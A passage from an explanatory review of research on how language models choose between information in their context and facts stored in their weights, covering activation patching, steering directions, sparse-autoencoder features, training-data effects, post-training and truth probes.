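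- For the stored answer, both prompts said to ignore the context, but one asked about France and the other about Italy.
- For the context answer, both prompts said to follow the context, but the passages named different cities.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes more than four billion possible sets of layers to copy. The researchers therefore searched step by step:

1. Copy the attention outputs from the first layer upwards, adding one layer at a time, until the source run's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer.
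2. Drop layers from the bottom of that range for as long as the answer still reaches 0.88.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, copy those layers too, until the answer leads the target run's answer by 0.3 at the output.

In the fine-tuned Llama, copying layers 12 to 16 (counting from 0) from an "ignore" run made the model answer from memory, and copying layers 13 to 15 from a "follow" run made it answer from context. To replace the stored answer, the researchers had to copy layers 15 to 21 and layer 24. To replace the context answer, they could copy layers 15 to 25 and layer 30, or only layers 24 to 31.

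After the researchers copied the "follow" instruction into layers 13 to 15, the context answer remained improbable until after layer 24. Because of this delay, the earlier layers seem to pass on which source to use, and later layers bring in the answer. The order is less clear for memory, because the layers that supply the stored answer overlap with those that carry the instruction. Different sets of layers can also produce the same result, so the layers found by the search are sufficient but not necessarily the only ones that work.

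### Setting one number at layer 16

Minder and colleagues then asked whether the instruction's effect could fit into a single dimension. They took the residual stream at the last position after layer 16, the last layer in the instruction's range. A direction there is a vector u of length 1, and the product u · h measures how far a state h extends along it. They replaced this one number in the target run with its value from the source run:

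h′ = h_target − (u · h_target) u + (u · h_source) u.

Suppose the value is 1.5 in a "follow" run and −1 in an "ignore" run. Patching the first run's value into the second run adds 2.5u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u to maximize the probability of the source run's answer, using only pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

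To use the direction as a switch, the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the number by hand. In Llama, they used 6 for context and −6 for memory. The table compares pair accuracy under the instruction with pair accuracy when they set the number instead. They fitted one direction for each model family, always in the version described in the first row.

| Version of the model | Llama: instruction | Llama: direction | Gemma: instruction | Gemma: direction | Mistral: instruction | Mistral: direction |
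|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 83% | 84% | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| Instruction-tuned only | 45% | 73% | 44% | 60% | 11% | 72% |
| Base model with ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 88% | 3% | 76% | 23% | 92% |
| Base model fine-tuned on the task | 83% | 20% | 78% | 8% | 97% | 40% |
| Base model with no examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A pair counts only if both settings work, so a score of 83 percent means each setting worked for at least 83 percent of the questions. The direction also worked well in models that had never trained on the task, often much better than the instruction did, so fine-tuning cannot be the only source of the direction's effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the direction also scored higher than the instruction on the questions with an extra step (69 percent against 35) and on arithmetic (41 against 31).

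The fine-tuned base models followed the written instruction in 78 to 97 percent of pairs, but the direction worked in only 8 to 40 percent. Minder and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights of these models had moved furthest from those of the model in which they fitted the direction. Whatever the reason, these models can choose a source on instruction without responding much to the direction. In Gemma, the direction reproduced little more than half of the instruction's effect, even in the model where the researchers had found it. Mistral's direction scored zero on arithmetic in every version tested.

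### Whether models use the direction themselves

Minder and colleagues suggest that a single fundamental subspace governs the choice between context and memory. They clearly showed that setting one number, the model's value along that subspace, can force the choice in several models. The evidence that this number determines the choice in ordinary use is weaker.

The forced values lie outside the range the models normally produce. The researchers used 6 and −6 for Llama, whose values in ordinary runs lie roughly between −3 and 2 in their plots. For Mistral they used 5 and −5, while ordinary values lie between about −2 and 0.5. Values this extreme could affect the answer through mechanisms that matter little at normal values.

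In model versions that followed the instruction more accurately, the ordinary values along the direction also differed more between "follow" and "ignore" prompts. The correlation was 0.91 in Llama, 0.87 in Mistral and 0.98 in Gemma. But each correlation is based on only 12 combinations of training and prompt format within one family, and all the prompts included an instruction about which source to use. Without one, a model that reads that London is the capital of Poland might resolve the conflict differently.

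A direct test would use prompts with no instruction. Researchers could check whether the value along the direction predicts whether the model will answer from context or memory, then set that value to its average in every run. If the direction controls the choice, fixing the value this way should change many answers.

A fitted direction can even control an output through a pathway that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a tiny network that copies its input x into a hidden state (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third number, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

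Suppose a target run has input 1, a source run has input 3, and we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number. The target's hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the patch had transferred the input. This happens because the useless first number differs between the runs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second number, which is normally zero.

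Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reviews the debate, including a reply that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. It also points out that such a patch can activate a silent pathway without making the state unusually large, so keeping values within their normal range does not rule the problem out. According to the 2023 paper, patches to the residual stream, the kind that Minder and colleagues used, are less prone to the illusion. But patching the direction that the paper validated in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole state, which suggests that some of the effect did not come from the network's normal computation.

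Success in models without fine-tuning is also inconclusive. The versions of a model share most of their structure, so a pathway that is unused in one could also be present but unused in another. The experiment that found a delay between the instruction and the answer is better evidence for a real signal, because it copied whole attention outputs and did not depend on a fitted direction.

### Selecting a value and weighing two sources

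Better evidence for a separate selector comes from a related task. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models with about 3 billion parameters prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They fitted a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which colour the model gives. A subspace fitted on one type of context, such as a counterfactual, also controlled the answer in others, such as beliefs and past events. This effect appeared in three model families and was well above that of random subspaces. It would be hard to explain if the fit had merely found a way to change one answer.

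Steele and colleagues conclude that the network stores the value in one place and selects which value to read in another. But both colours are in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that the same mechanism chooses between something the model has read and something it remembers. They also found that one subspace controlled the value a model reported and a different one controlled the value it used in a further inference, so there may be no single switch even when both values are in the prompt.

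The effect of a direction also depends on how later layers respond to it. *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) studied prompts that give two people different colours and ask about one of them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength helped the model select the right colour in one kind of prompt and hindered it in another. In Llama-3.2-1B, some pathways through later layers counteracted others. A direction could therefore look like a switch in one set of prompts without having a fixed meaning across all prompts.

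A single dimension may also be too few to describe how a model uses context and memory. A midpoint on a scale from memory to context could mean that the model is using both sources heavily or neither. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) found that separating the two contributions required two dimensions in three instruction-tuned models. When the models explained their answers, unsupported explanations lay close to the memory axis, while faithful ones drew on both sources more evenly. Minder and colleagues could not have observed this, because each of their prompts required an answer from only one source.

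### Steering from choices made without an instruction

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, began with choices that models made on their own. They gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B passages with false answers. Before each passage came three examples in which the passage agreed with the model's stored answer, so the examples favoured neither source. The researchers then compared the models' internal states when they answered from context and when they answered from memory.

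This is closer to ordinary use but less controlled than comparing paired prompts. The two groups contain different questions, and those answered from memory probably concern better-known facts, which may also make the internal states differ.

To find the relevant differences, Zhao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, ideally with one recognisable meaning per feature. Their method, SpARE, selects the features whose activity is most informative about which source the model used. To steer towards memory, it subtracts the features typical of context answers and adds those typical of memory answers:

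h′ = h + α · (added features − removed features).

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. SpARE never removes more of a feature than is present or adds more than is needed to reach the feature's typical level.

On NQ-Swap, a set of questions made with Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping method, steering Llama-3-8B towards context raised context answers from 42.7 to 77.7 percent. Steering it towards memory raised memory answers from 26.6 to 47.5 percent. On a second set, Macnoise, context answers rose from 69.4 to 92.2 percent and memory answers from 19.0 to 30.7 percent. Putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt worked nearly as well on NQ-Swap, with 73.4 percent for context and 43.7 percent for memory.

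Every method that Zhao and colleagues tested was less effective at steering the model towards memory than towards context, whereas a simple switch should work about equally well in both directions. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they strengthened a memory head. This is probably because the network has to recall the stored answer as well as select memory as the source. When Zhao and colleagues removed features without adding any, the model gave neither answer correctly. The features typical of one source therefore do more than choose between two ready answers.

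SpARE worked best in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers edited layers 13 to 16, close to where Minder and colleagues found the instruction's effect in Llama-3.1-8B. This is encouraging because the two groups used different methods and different kinds of choice. But the location is not exact, since *REAL* (2025), another method for choosing layers, also found layers 5, 11 and 12 of Llama-3-8B useful.

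Many of SpARE's features were unnecessary. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B and found that some changed more answers alone than the whole set did. They selected eight features that many others help to activate. On NQ-Swap questions that Gemma had answered from memory, steering with these eight produced the context answer 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for SpARE. When passage and memory agreed, accuracy stayed at 99.2 percent with the eight features but fell to 76.8 percent with SpARE.

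Their most effective feature made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. This suggests that a setting and a competition can coexist, with an early signal favouring the passage by strengthening the copying that competes with recall. The pattern for this feature formed gradually over layers 26 to 29, and Zhang and colleagues do not rule out backup circuits that do the same job. The evidence therefore fits a signal that biases the competition better than a single switch that replaces it.

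### Whether the signal carries over to code

Bae and colleagues tested whether one signal governs the choice between context and memory in every task, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the first generated token, to predict which of the two the reply would follow. If the signal is the same in every task, a probe trained on questions about facts should also work on programming problems.

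The probes worked well when trained and tested in the same domain, especially in later layers. But when the researchers trained them on capitals and Olympic medallists and tested them on code with supposedly deprecated functions, accuracy in most layers was close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Some layers in each of the three models did significantly better. The strongest results came from layers 18 to 21 of the largest model, where accuracy reached 80.65 percent. That is the best result from many layers across three models, so it probably overstates how well the signal transfers. Still, success in several neighbouring layers is less likely to be a coincidence than a single high score.

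A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a case in which a probe could detect a prompt's moral framing in a model's internal state, but that information had no measurable effect on the model's judgements. Bae and colleagues therefore also tried steering. At best, it succeeded 12.6 percent more often than a random baseline, and the result depended on model size, the task and the direction of steering.

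Programming may not involve a single choice between context and memory. The models mostly kept using functions that the prompt had called deprecated. Larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest one did, whereas on capitals they relied more on memory. When the prompt named a replacement function, the largest model was much more likely than the others to write code containing both the old function and the new one. Different lines of a program can draw on different sources, so the model's state at the program's first token need not contain a decision for the whole reply.

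### Directions that barely affect the word scores

The studies above looked for a signal that selects between context and memory. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks more like a channel that carries information from the context to the answer. Some directions in the residual stream have little effect on the word scores that the model calculates from it. The researchers call the weakest 5 percent of directions the "dark space", which has 205 dimensions in the models they examined most closely. Methods such as the logit lens can barely detect what it contains, but later layers can still read it.

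In layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the dark components among the positions of the prompt, left the rest of each vector in place, and rescaled each vector to its original length. They did not alter the first token, where the dark space has a known, separate function. As a control, they shuffled other directions, chosen to harm the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer a higher probability than the alternative. The target was the context's answer on the first two sets and the true answer on the others, which were yes-no questions with no passage.

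| Questions | Qwen3-8B unchanged | Qwen3-8B, control | Qwen3-8B, dark space | Llama-3.1-8B unchanged | Llama-3.1-8B, dark space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (context) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (context) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

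In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark space greatly reduced the use of context and left memory almost intact, while the control mainly harmed memory. These opposite effects are much stronger evidence together than either would be alone, because general damage cannot explain both. The effect was far smaller in Llama.

The comparison is somewhat biased against context, however, because shuffling positions affects much less text when a question has no passage, and a yes-no answer may be easier to preserve than a name. A better test would use the same stored answers, but in the format of the context questions and with an irrelevant passage in the prompt.

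Two further results suggest that the dark space helps the network retrieve text rather than choose between context and memory. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging dark components between prompts nearly eliminated the model's ability to repeat a string of random tokens, a task with no stored answer to conflict with the context. When Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark space on NQ-Swap, the stored answer became more probable, but an unrelated name found in neither the passage nor the model's memory gained almost as much. If shuffling had switched the model to memory, it should have favoured the stored answer over the unrelated name.

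Scaling the dark components up or down also changed how often the models followed the context. Enlarging them raised context use in both models, though in Llama the effect peaked at a modest strength and then declined. Because these components both track and influence context use, they could easily be mistaken for the mechanism by which the model chooses between context and memory, even if they only reflect how well it processes the passage.

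Kuleshova et al. and Minder et al. both studied the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could calculate how much of the fitted direction lies in the dark space. A large overlap would suggest that the direction works partly by controlling whether information from the passage gets through. If the overlap is small, the signal for which source to use would be more clearly distinct from the channel that carries this information.

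## How training sets the balance

Training a model to predict the next word teaches it both to recall facts and to copy them. Suppose a biography first gives a chemist's birthplace as Lyon and later mentions that she returned to Lyon, the city of her birth. Nothing before the first mention names the city, so a model can predict it reliably only if it has stored the fact. When the city comes up again, the model can also copy the name from the earlier text. Both methods reduce the training error, so the balance between them depends on how well each works on the training text.

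Earlier experiments with classifiers on simpler tasks suggest the same. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that models learn to use the context when related examples appear close together in the training data, and otherwise store information in their weights. Models trained on data with a few very common items and many rare ones learned to do both. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues ran similar experiments on language models and added conflicts between the context and the knowledge stored in the weights.

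### A model trained on 50,000 invented people

Kim and colleagues trained 8-layer networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They described each person in six differently worded paragraphs, used five for training and kept the sixth for testing. Every 100 training steps they ran three tests:

- **Recall:** the model completes a sentence about a person from the training data, with no other information in the prompt.
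- **Context use:** the model completes a sentence about a person it has never encountered, after reading a paragraph about that person and paragraphs about two others.
- **Conflict:** the model completes a sentence about a person from the training data, after reading a version of the biography with false details.

When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts from training but not to copy them from context, and it answered from memory when the two conflicted. Models trained on documents with two paragraphs about each of three people, in random order, learned both skills, starting with copying. Copying may have come first because one procedure works for every name, while recall requires learning each person separately.

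When the context contradicted what it had learned, the model trained on repeated facts consistently gave the answer in the context, even though it gave the true answers an average probability of 0.998 without any context. This fits its training data, in which the two paragraphs about a person never disagreed, so copying was always right and even near-perfect recall could not beat it. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the source's reliability r was 1, higher than any realistic confidence q in a stored answer.

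### One wrong detail in a hundred

Next, the researchers replaced 1 percent of the details in each document's opening paragraph with random alternatives. Early in training, the model still followed the context when it conflicted with memory, but it switched to memory as its recall improved. Copying from the opening paragraph was now right only 99 percent of the time, while by the end of training the model gave the true answers a probability of 0.997. More errors made the switch happen sooner.

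The errors also made the model worse at using context about people it had never encountered. By the end of training it answered only 31.5 percent of questions about these people correctly, although it had no stored answer to compete with the one in the prompt. To accept a new fact, a model must therefore have kept the ability to read it from the context, even when the fact contradicts nothing it has stored. As training went on, the model's attention moved from the detail in the context to the person's name, as if it were retrieving stored facts about someone it had never read about. Kim and colleagues suggest that once recall was good enough, the copying circuits received less and less training and gradually decayed.

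In real text, a few people appear very often and most appear rarely. To imitate this, the researchers made the rth most common person appear with a frequency proportional to 1/r. With 50,000 people, the most common 5 percent account for about 74 percent of all appearances, and the rarest 5 percent for less than half a percent. The model cannot learn the rare people well, so it continues to benefit from copying. The table shows accuracy on people the model had never encountered.

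| Details replaced in training | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the training data mentioned some people far more often than others and contained 1 percent errors, the model accepted only 1.75 percent of false details about the most common people and answered from memory 97 percent of the time. For the rarest people, it still favoured the context, sometimes even when it could recall the right answer. The gap between 84 percent acceptance for unknown people and 1.75 percent for familiar ones is among the clearest evidence that models accept new facts more readily when those facts don't contradict what they learned in training. Differences in topic or wording cannot explain the gap, because all the names are invented and the sentences follow the same patterns.

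But the gap depends on whether the training data contains errors. A model trained on data with the same skewed frequencies but no errors accepted 69.5 percent of false details about the most common people. Kim and colleagues also sorted facts into ten groups by the model's confidence in its stored answer. Resistance to false details rose with confidence in the model trained with errors, but was low at every confidence level in the model trained without them.

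This pattern appeared only when the training text combined repetition, errors and skewed frequencies. Without repetition, training does not reward copying. Without errors, copying is always at least as good as recall, so relying on recall gives no advantage even when the model is confident in a stored fact. If everyone appears equally often, the model learns about each person about equally well and its copying declines. When all three conditions are present, the model does best by recalling facts about familiar people and copying facts about unfamiliar ones.

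The degree of skew and the number of people also matter. When the skew was much milder, context use decayed again, and when it was much stronger, the model failed to learn recall because most people appeared too rarely. Recall also failed when the researchers increased the number of people to 100,000 or 200,000. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but unless they also trained for longer, the model saw each person less often, which could also explain the failure.

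The 1 percent figure probably does not apply to real text. The artificial errors were random and occurred only in the opening paragraph, while mistakes on the web often spread from one page to another. A model trained on many documents that repeat the same mistake may store it as a fact instead of learning to rely less on the context.

### The same sequence in Pythia

Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in its training, so Kim and colleagues could check whether real models develop in the same order. They tested recall with real countries, context use with 100 invented countries with invented capitals, and conflict with real countries paired with false capitals.

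Pythia-6.9B learned to use the context before it could recall capitals. When the context conflicted with its memory, it favoured the context early in training and its memory later, while its use of context for invented countries stayed high. Models from 70 million parameters upwards showed the same shift, and the larger ones ended with a stronger preference for memory. Olmo-7B, another model with public checkpoints, developed similarly.

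These results match the experiments with invented people but do not establish the cause, because nobody has retrained Pythia on a web-sized collection of text with the contradictions removed. Stronger recall alone might explain the shift in Pythia, although it was not enough in the small model trained without errors.

### Instruction tuning can move models either way

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests paired with good responses. Kim and colleagues repeated the conflict test on versions of the two models tuned on Tulu, a public collection of such examples. After tuning, Pythia-6.9B accepted the false capital 78 percent of the time, up from 5 percent, and answered from memory 18 percent of the time, down from 87 percent. Olmo-7B accepted the false capital 72 percent of the time, up from 39 percent, and answered from memory 21 percent of the time, down from 55 percent.

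In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. They tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B repeatedly during instruction tuning, using invented accounts of world events and altered biographies and quotations. One task asked for a phrase that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy", so the model had to override the familiar "fonder". As Llama2-7B trained on the Tulu dataset, its reliance on the context rose from 30 to 60 percent and then fell to about 35 percent. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began.

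The disagreement comes partly from when the models were measured. Kim and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, while Goyal and colleagues also measured them during tuning. Llama2-7B fell 25 points from its peak but finished 5 points above where it started, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a small gain. Goyal and colleagues also saw a rise and then a fall when they tuned Pythia-6.9B on Tulu, a combination Kim and colleagues had tested too.

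Timing does not explain why acceptance in Kim and colleagues' Pythia ended as high as 78 percent. The kinds of conflict tested may explain part of it. Kim and colleagues paired countries with false capitals, while Goyal and colleagues embedded many of their false answers in longer passages or set them against famous quotations. Goyal and colleagues also trained their models differently, mostly using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Neither group ran the other's tests, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

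### Examples that do not need their context

Goyal and colleagues also looked for the cause of the decline. About 5 percent of the examples in Alpaca, another instruction dataset, mentioned countries or capitals, but removing them did not prevent a decline on questions about capitals. Keeping only the roughly 30 percent of examples that came with a context did not prevent it either.

The effect of a training example depended on whether the model needed the context to answer it. A model can answer "Lionel Messi plays for which country?" from memory even if the prompt includes an overview of his career, but it cannot rank players by their scores without seeing the scores. The researchers measured this by removing the context and testing how well the model could predict each response. When they dropped the 25 percent of Alpaca examples that were easiest to predict this way, reliance on the context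 barely fell. The same filter stopped the decline on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer.

They explain the rise and fall with a one-layer network that reads a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "capital". The score of an answer a is

score(a) = σ_c · v_c(a) + σ_s · v_s(a) + σ_r · v_r(a).

Each σ is the attention paid to one of the three inputs, and each v is how strongly that input promotes the answer. The three attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the subject leaves less for the other two.

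A model might train on two examples, one that needs its context and one that does not. With made-up numbers, the model at first gives the right answers probabilities of 0.05 and 0.70. As with surprising facts, each example changes the model in proportion to 1 minus the probability of its right answer, here 0.95 and 0.30. The example that needs its context has the larger effect, and attention moves towards the context. Later the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80, which leaves 0.05 and 0.20, so the other example has the larger effect. Its subject predicts the answer better than its context does, so attention moves back to the subject.

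Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in their simplified network under certain assumptions. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on Alpaca, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in answers. The filtering experiments are better evidence because they changed the training data. Their results also fit the experiments with invented people, in which models used the context less once recall was enough for most predictions.

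Instruction datasets may contain too few examples whose responses depend on the context provided. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples were rare in all three datasets it analysed. One remedy is to place relevant text before the responses used in training, as *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes. However, in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models fine-tuned with more context became more accurate when the prompt contained helpful text, but generally less accurate when it contained no such text or contradicted the correct answer.

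### Newer models resist short claims more

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three newer models. They stated each false fact either in one sentence or in a coherent passage with supporting details. The table shows how often the models accepted these false facts.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
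|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much more resistant to a single false sentence but hardly protected them from a persuasive passage. Some tuned models were also more likely to give neither answer. Gemma did so on 48 of 870 prompts, up from none before tuning, which explains at most 6 points of the 50-point drop.

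For short claims, these results contradict those for Pythia and Olmo. A likely reason is the difference in training. Pythia and Olmo were tuned on a 2023 collection of examples, while Meta, Alibaba and Google tuned the newer models on their own data, probably in several stages. Claim length cannot be the reason, since Kim and colleagues also used simple false statements about capitals. Instruction tuning covers too many kinds of training data to have one effect on context use. It mostly lowered acceptance in Du and colleagues' tests of different phrasings, and its effect varied between model families in the replication by Fouilhé and colleagues.

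Tuning seems to adjust existing parts of the network more than it creates new ones. Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by their influence on the choice between context and memory, and the top heads were mostly the same before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most strongly favored context lowered acceptance of the new information by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models, while suppressing random heads in late layers had almost no effect.

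### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Different kinds of post-training can affect the same model very differently. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and tested it on false statements about facts it knew. Before this training, the model gave the context's false answer in 55.8 percent of the replies that contained either that answer or the true one.

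Fine-tuning on examples of conflict raised acceptance of conflicting information by an average of 6.3 points over four runs, and by 4.4 points compared with similar training without conflicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, raised it by 9.2 points. On questions similar to those used for DPO, acceptance rose from 58.6 to 96.4 percent. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DPO's effect on context use depended on incidental differences between the contexts of preferred and rejected responses.

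Five versions of reinforcement learning with GRPO changed acceptance by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem and is trained towards those that score above the group's average. Only one of the five versions directly rewarded choosing the context over memory, and it gained just 0.8 points in a single run.

If all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO, and this happened on 61 percent of the training problems. Gupta and Gupta tried to make the answers more varied with a short round of supervised training. Afterwards, the share of problems in which at least one of eight attempts gave the context's answer rose from 38 to 45 percent, but GRPO still added only 0.1 points. This is a weak test of whether identical rewards limited GRPO's gains, because about 62 percent of the groups still had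 them.

### Reinforcement learning with a known prior

The researchers behind *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* built a game in which they could set a model's prior and calculate the ideal response to new evidence. The player has to remove obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest 80 percent of the time. In a share ν of cases the chest has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed key looks the same either way. After k failures, the probability that the chest has changed is

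π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k].

If 5 percent of chests have changed, the probability π that a given chest is one of them is 21 percent after the key fails once, 57 percent after two failures and 87 percent after three. With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 · (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is therefore the better choice once π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent, which takes two failures.

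The researchers wrote nine million games in which a scripted player changed tools with probability π(k), and trained small language models from scratch on these games. The researchers controlled how often each rule appeared, how often it changed, and, in some experiments, how often the player switched in time. The models reproduced the script closely. For a rule that changed 5 percent of the time, they assigned the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two.

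GRPO then made the models more decisive. The hammer's share fell to 10 percent after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and rose to 77 percent after two. When the rule changed 30 percent of the time, one failure was enough to justify switching, and the hammer's share at that point rose from 67 to 84 percent. Although the key earned most of the rewards, the training did not make the models keep choosing it when they should have switched. The models' probabilities no longer matched the ideal beliefs, but the models won more often.

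This worked only if the models already switched often enough for GRPO to reward it. When the training games showed a switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and GRPO removed a quarter to a half of the small probability the models had given the hammer. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched in time and won:

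expected successful groups = Σ_i r · [1 − (1 − q_i)^N].

Here q_i is the chance that one attempt at problem i switches and succeeds, N is the number of attempts in a group, and r is how often each problem appears. With about 35 successful groups, the model learned to switch in half of the runs.

Suppose q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 2 percent for changed chests, which make up 5 percent of problems, and the budget is 102,400 attempts. Groups of 4 give 1,280 groups with a changed chest, of which about 99 should include a success. Groups of 256 give only 20 such groups, so at most 20 can include one. In an experiment with this budget, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A larger budget also helped. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before.

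### Why well-practised rules did not resist more

In the game, each failure changed the models' choices less for rules they had seen in only 900 games than for rules they had seen more often. One might expect the opposite, that a model would abandon a rule less easily the more often it had seen it.

The extra games probably had this effect because they showed how often the rule changed and what the scripted player did after each failure, so the models learned when to abandon the rule as well as when to use it. Documents about Poland repeat that its capital is Warsaw but rarely show anyone correctly abandoning that answer. Frequent exposure to a fact may therefore make a model more resistant to conflicting information, while frequent exposure to a rule with known exceptions makes it more responsive. In a Bayesian calculation, the prior depends on how often the rule changes, not on how often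 the model has seen it.

A first test on OLMo-3-7B, whose prior comes from ordinary text, showed the more familiar pattern of less switching when the prior is strong. After one failure, the final model switched tools 95 percent of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74 percent for rules with a strong one. Part of this difference existed before any failure, because the model was already less likely to try another tool when the prior was strong. The model did not play whole games well enough for the researchers to train it with GRPO. A failed action is also a different kind of evidence from a sentence that asserts a false fact, so the game is only a partial guide to how models handle factual conflicts.

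### Errors in training data as a lever

If errors in training text affect how far a model trusts the context, developers could adjust that trust by changing the error rate. Kim and colleagues tested this by briefly training models further on text about 1,000 invented people. A model first trained on text with 1 percent errors relied less on memory after further training on clean text. A model first trained on clean text relied more on memory after further training on text with errors, especially for facts it knew well. The effect grew as the error rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

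Kim and colleagues suggest including more errors in training for systems that search the open web, and fewer for systems that use curated legal or medical databases. Longpre and colleagues' results with T5, a larger model, give this some support. T5 ignored passages more often after fine-tuning on passages that frequently lacked the answer. But the direct evidence comes from 8-layer networks and artificial biographies. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the extra errors in this last experiment also reduced the use of context for unknown people, as they had in the original training.

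The error rate in training documents also affects how much a model trusts documents in general. The model learns to tell reliable documents from unreliable ones only if the errors are linked to something it can recognise, such as the source. Training on random mistakes may not make a model any better at rejecting a coherent passage that an attacker has written to mislead it.

Training a model to follow its context can also have drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the Alpaca dataset, equal to 10 percent of its size, and trained the model to follow them. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but not altered quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. When the added passages made up only 1 percent of the Tulu training data, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the model improved little on the biographies and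 its reliance on the context still declined.

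## Whether an accepted claim is represented as true

An acceptance rate measures only what a model writes. A model that answers "London" when asked for the capital of Poland may now treat that as true in all its reasoning, or it may only be following the text in its context. Researchers distinguish these cases by testing whether the model repeats the claim, reasons from it when answering other questions, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

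Models find it harder to reason from a claim that contradicts their stored knowledge than to repeat it, but even a model that reasons from such a claim may still reject it as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

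### What a truth probe measures

To examine internal representation, researchers use truth probes. They show a model many true and false statements, record the residual stream at the end of each one, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. For a state h, a typical probe gives

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where w is the fitted direction and b sets the threshold. The direction that switches a model between context and memory is supposed to indicate which source to use, whereas w is supposed to indicate whether a statement is true, wherever it came from.

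A high probe output shows that the model's internal state resembles the states produced by the true statements used to fit the probe. True statements also tend to be more familiar, more widely believed and closer to what a helpful assistant would say, so the probe may have learned any of these properties instead of truth. The output also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

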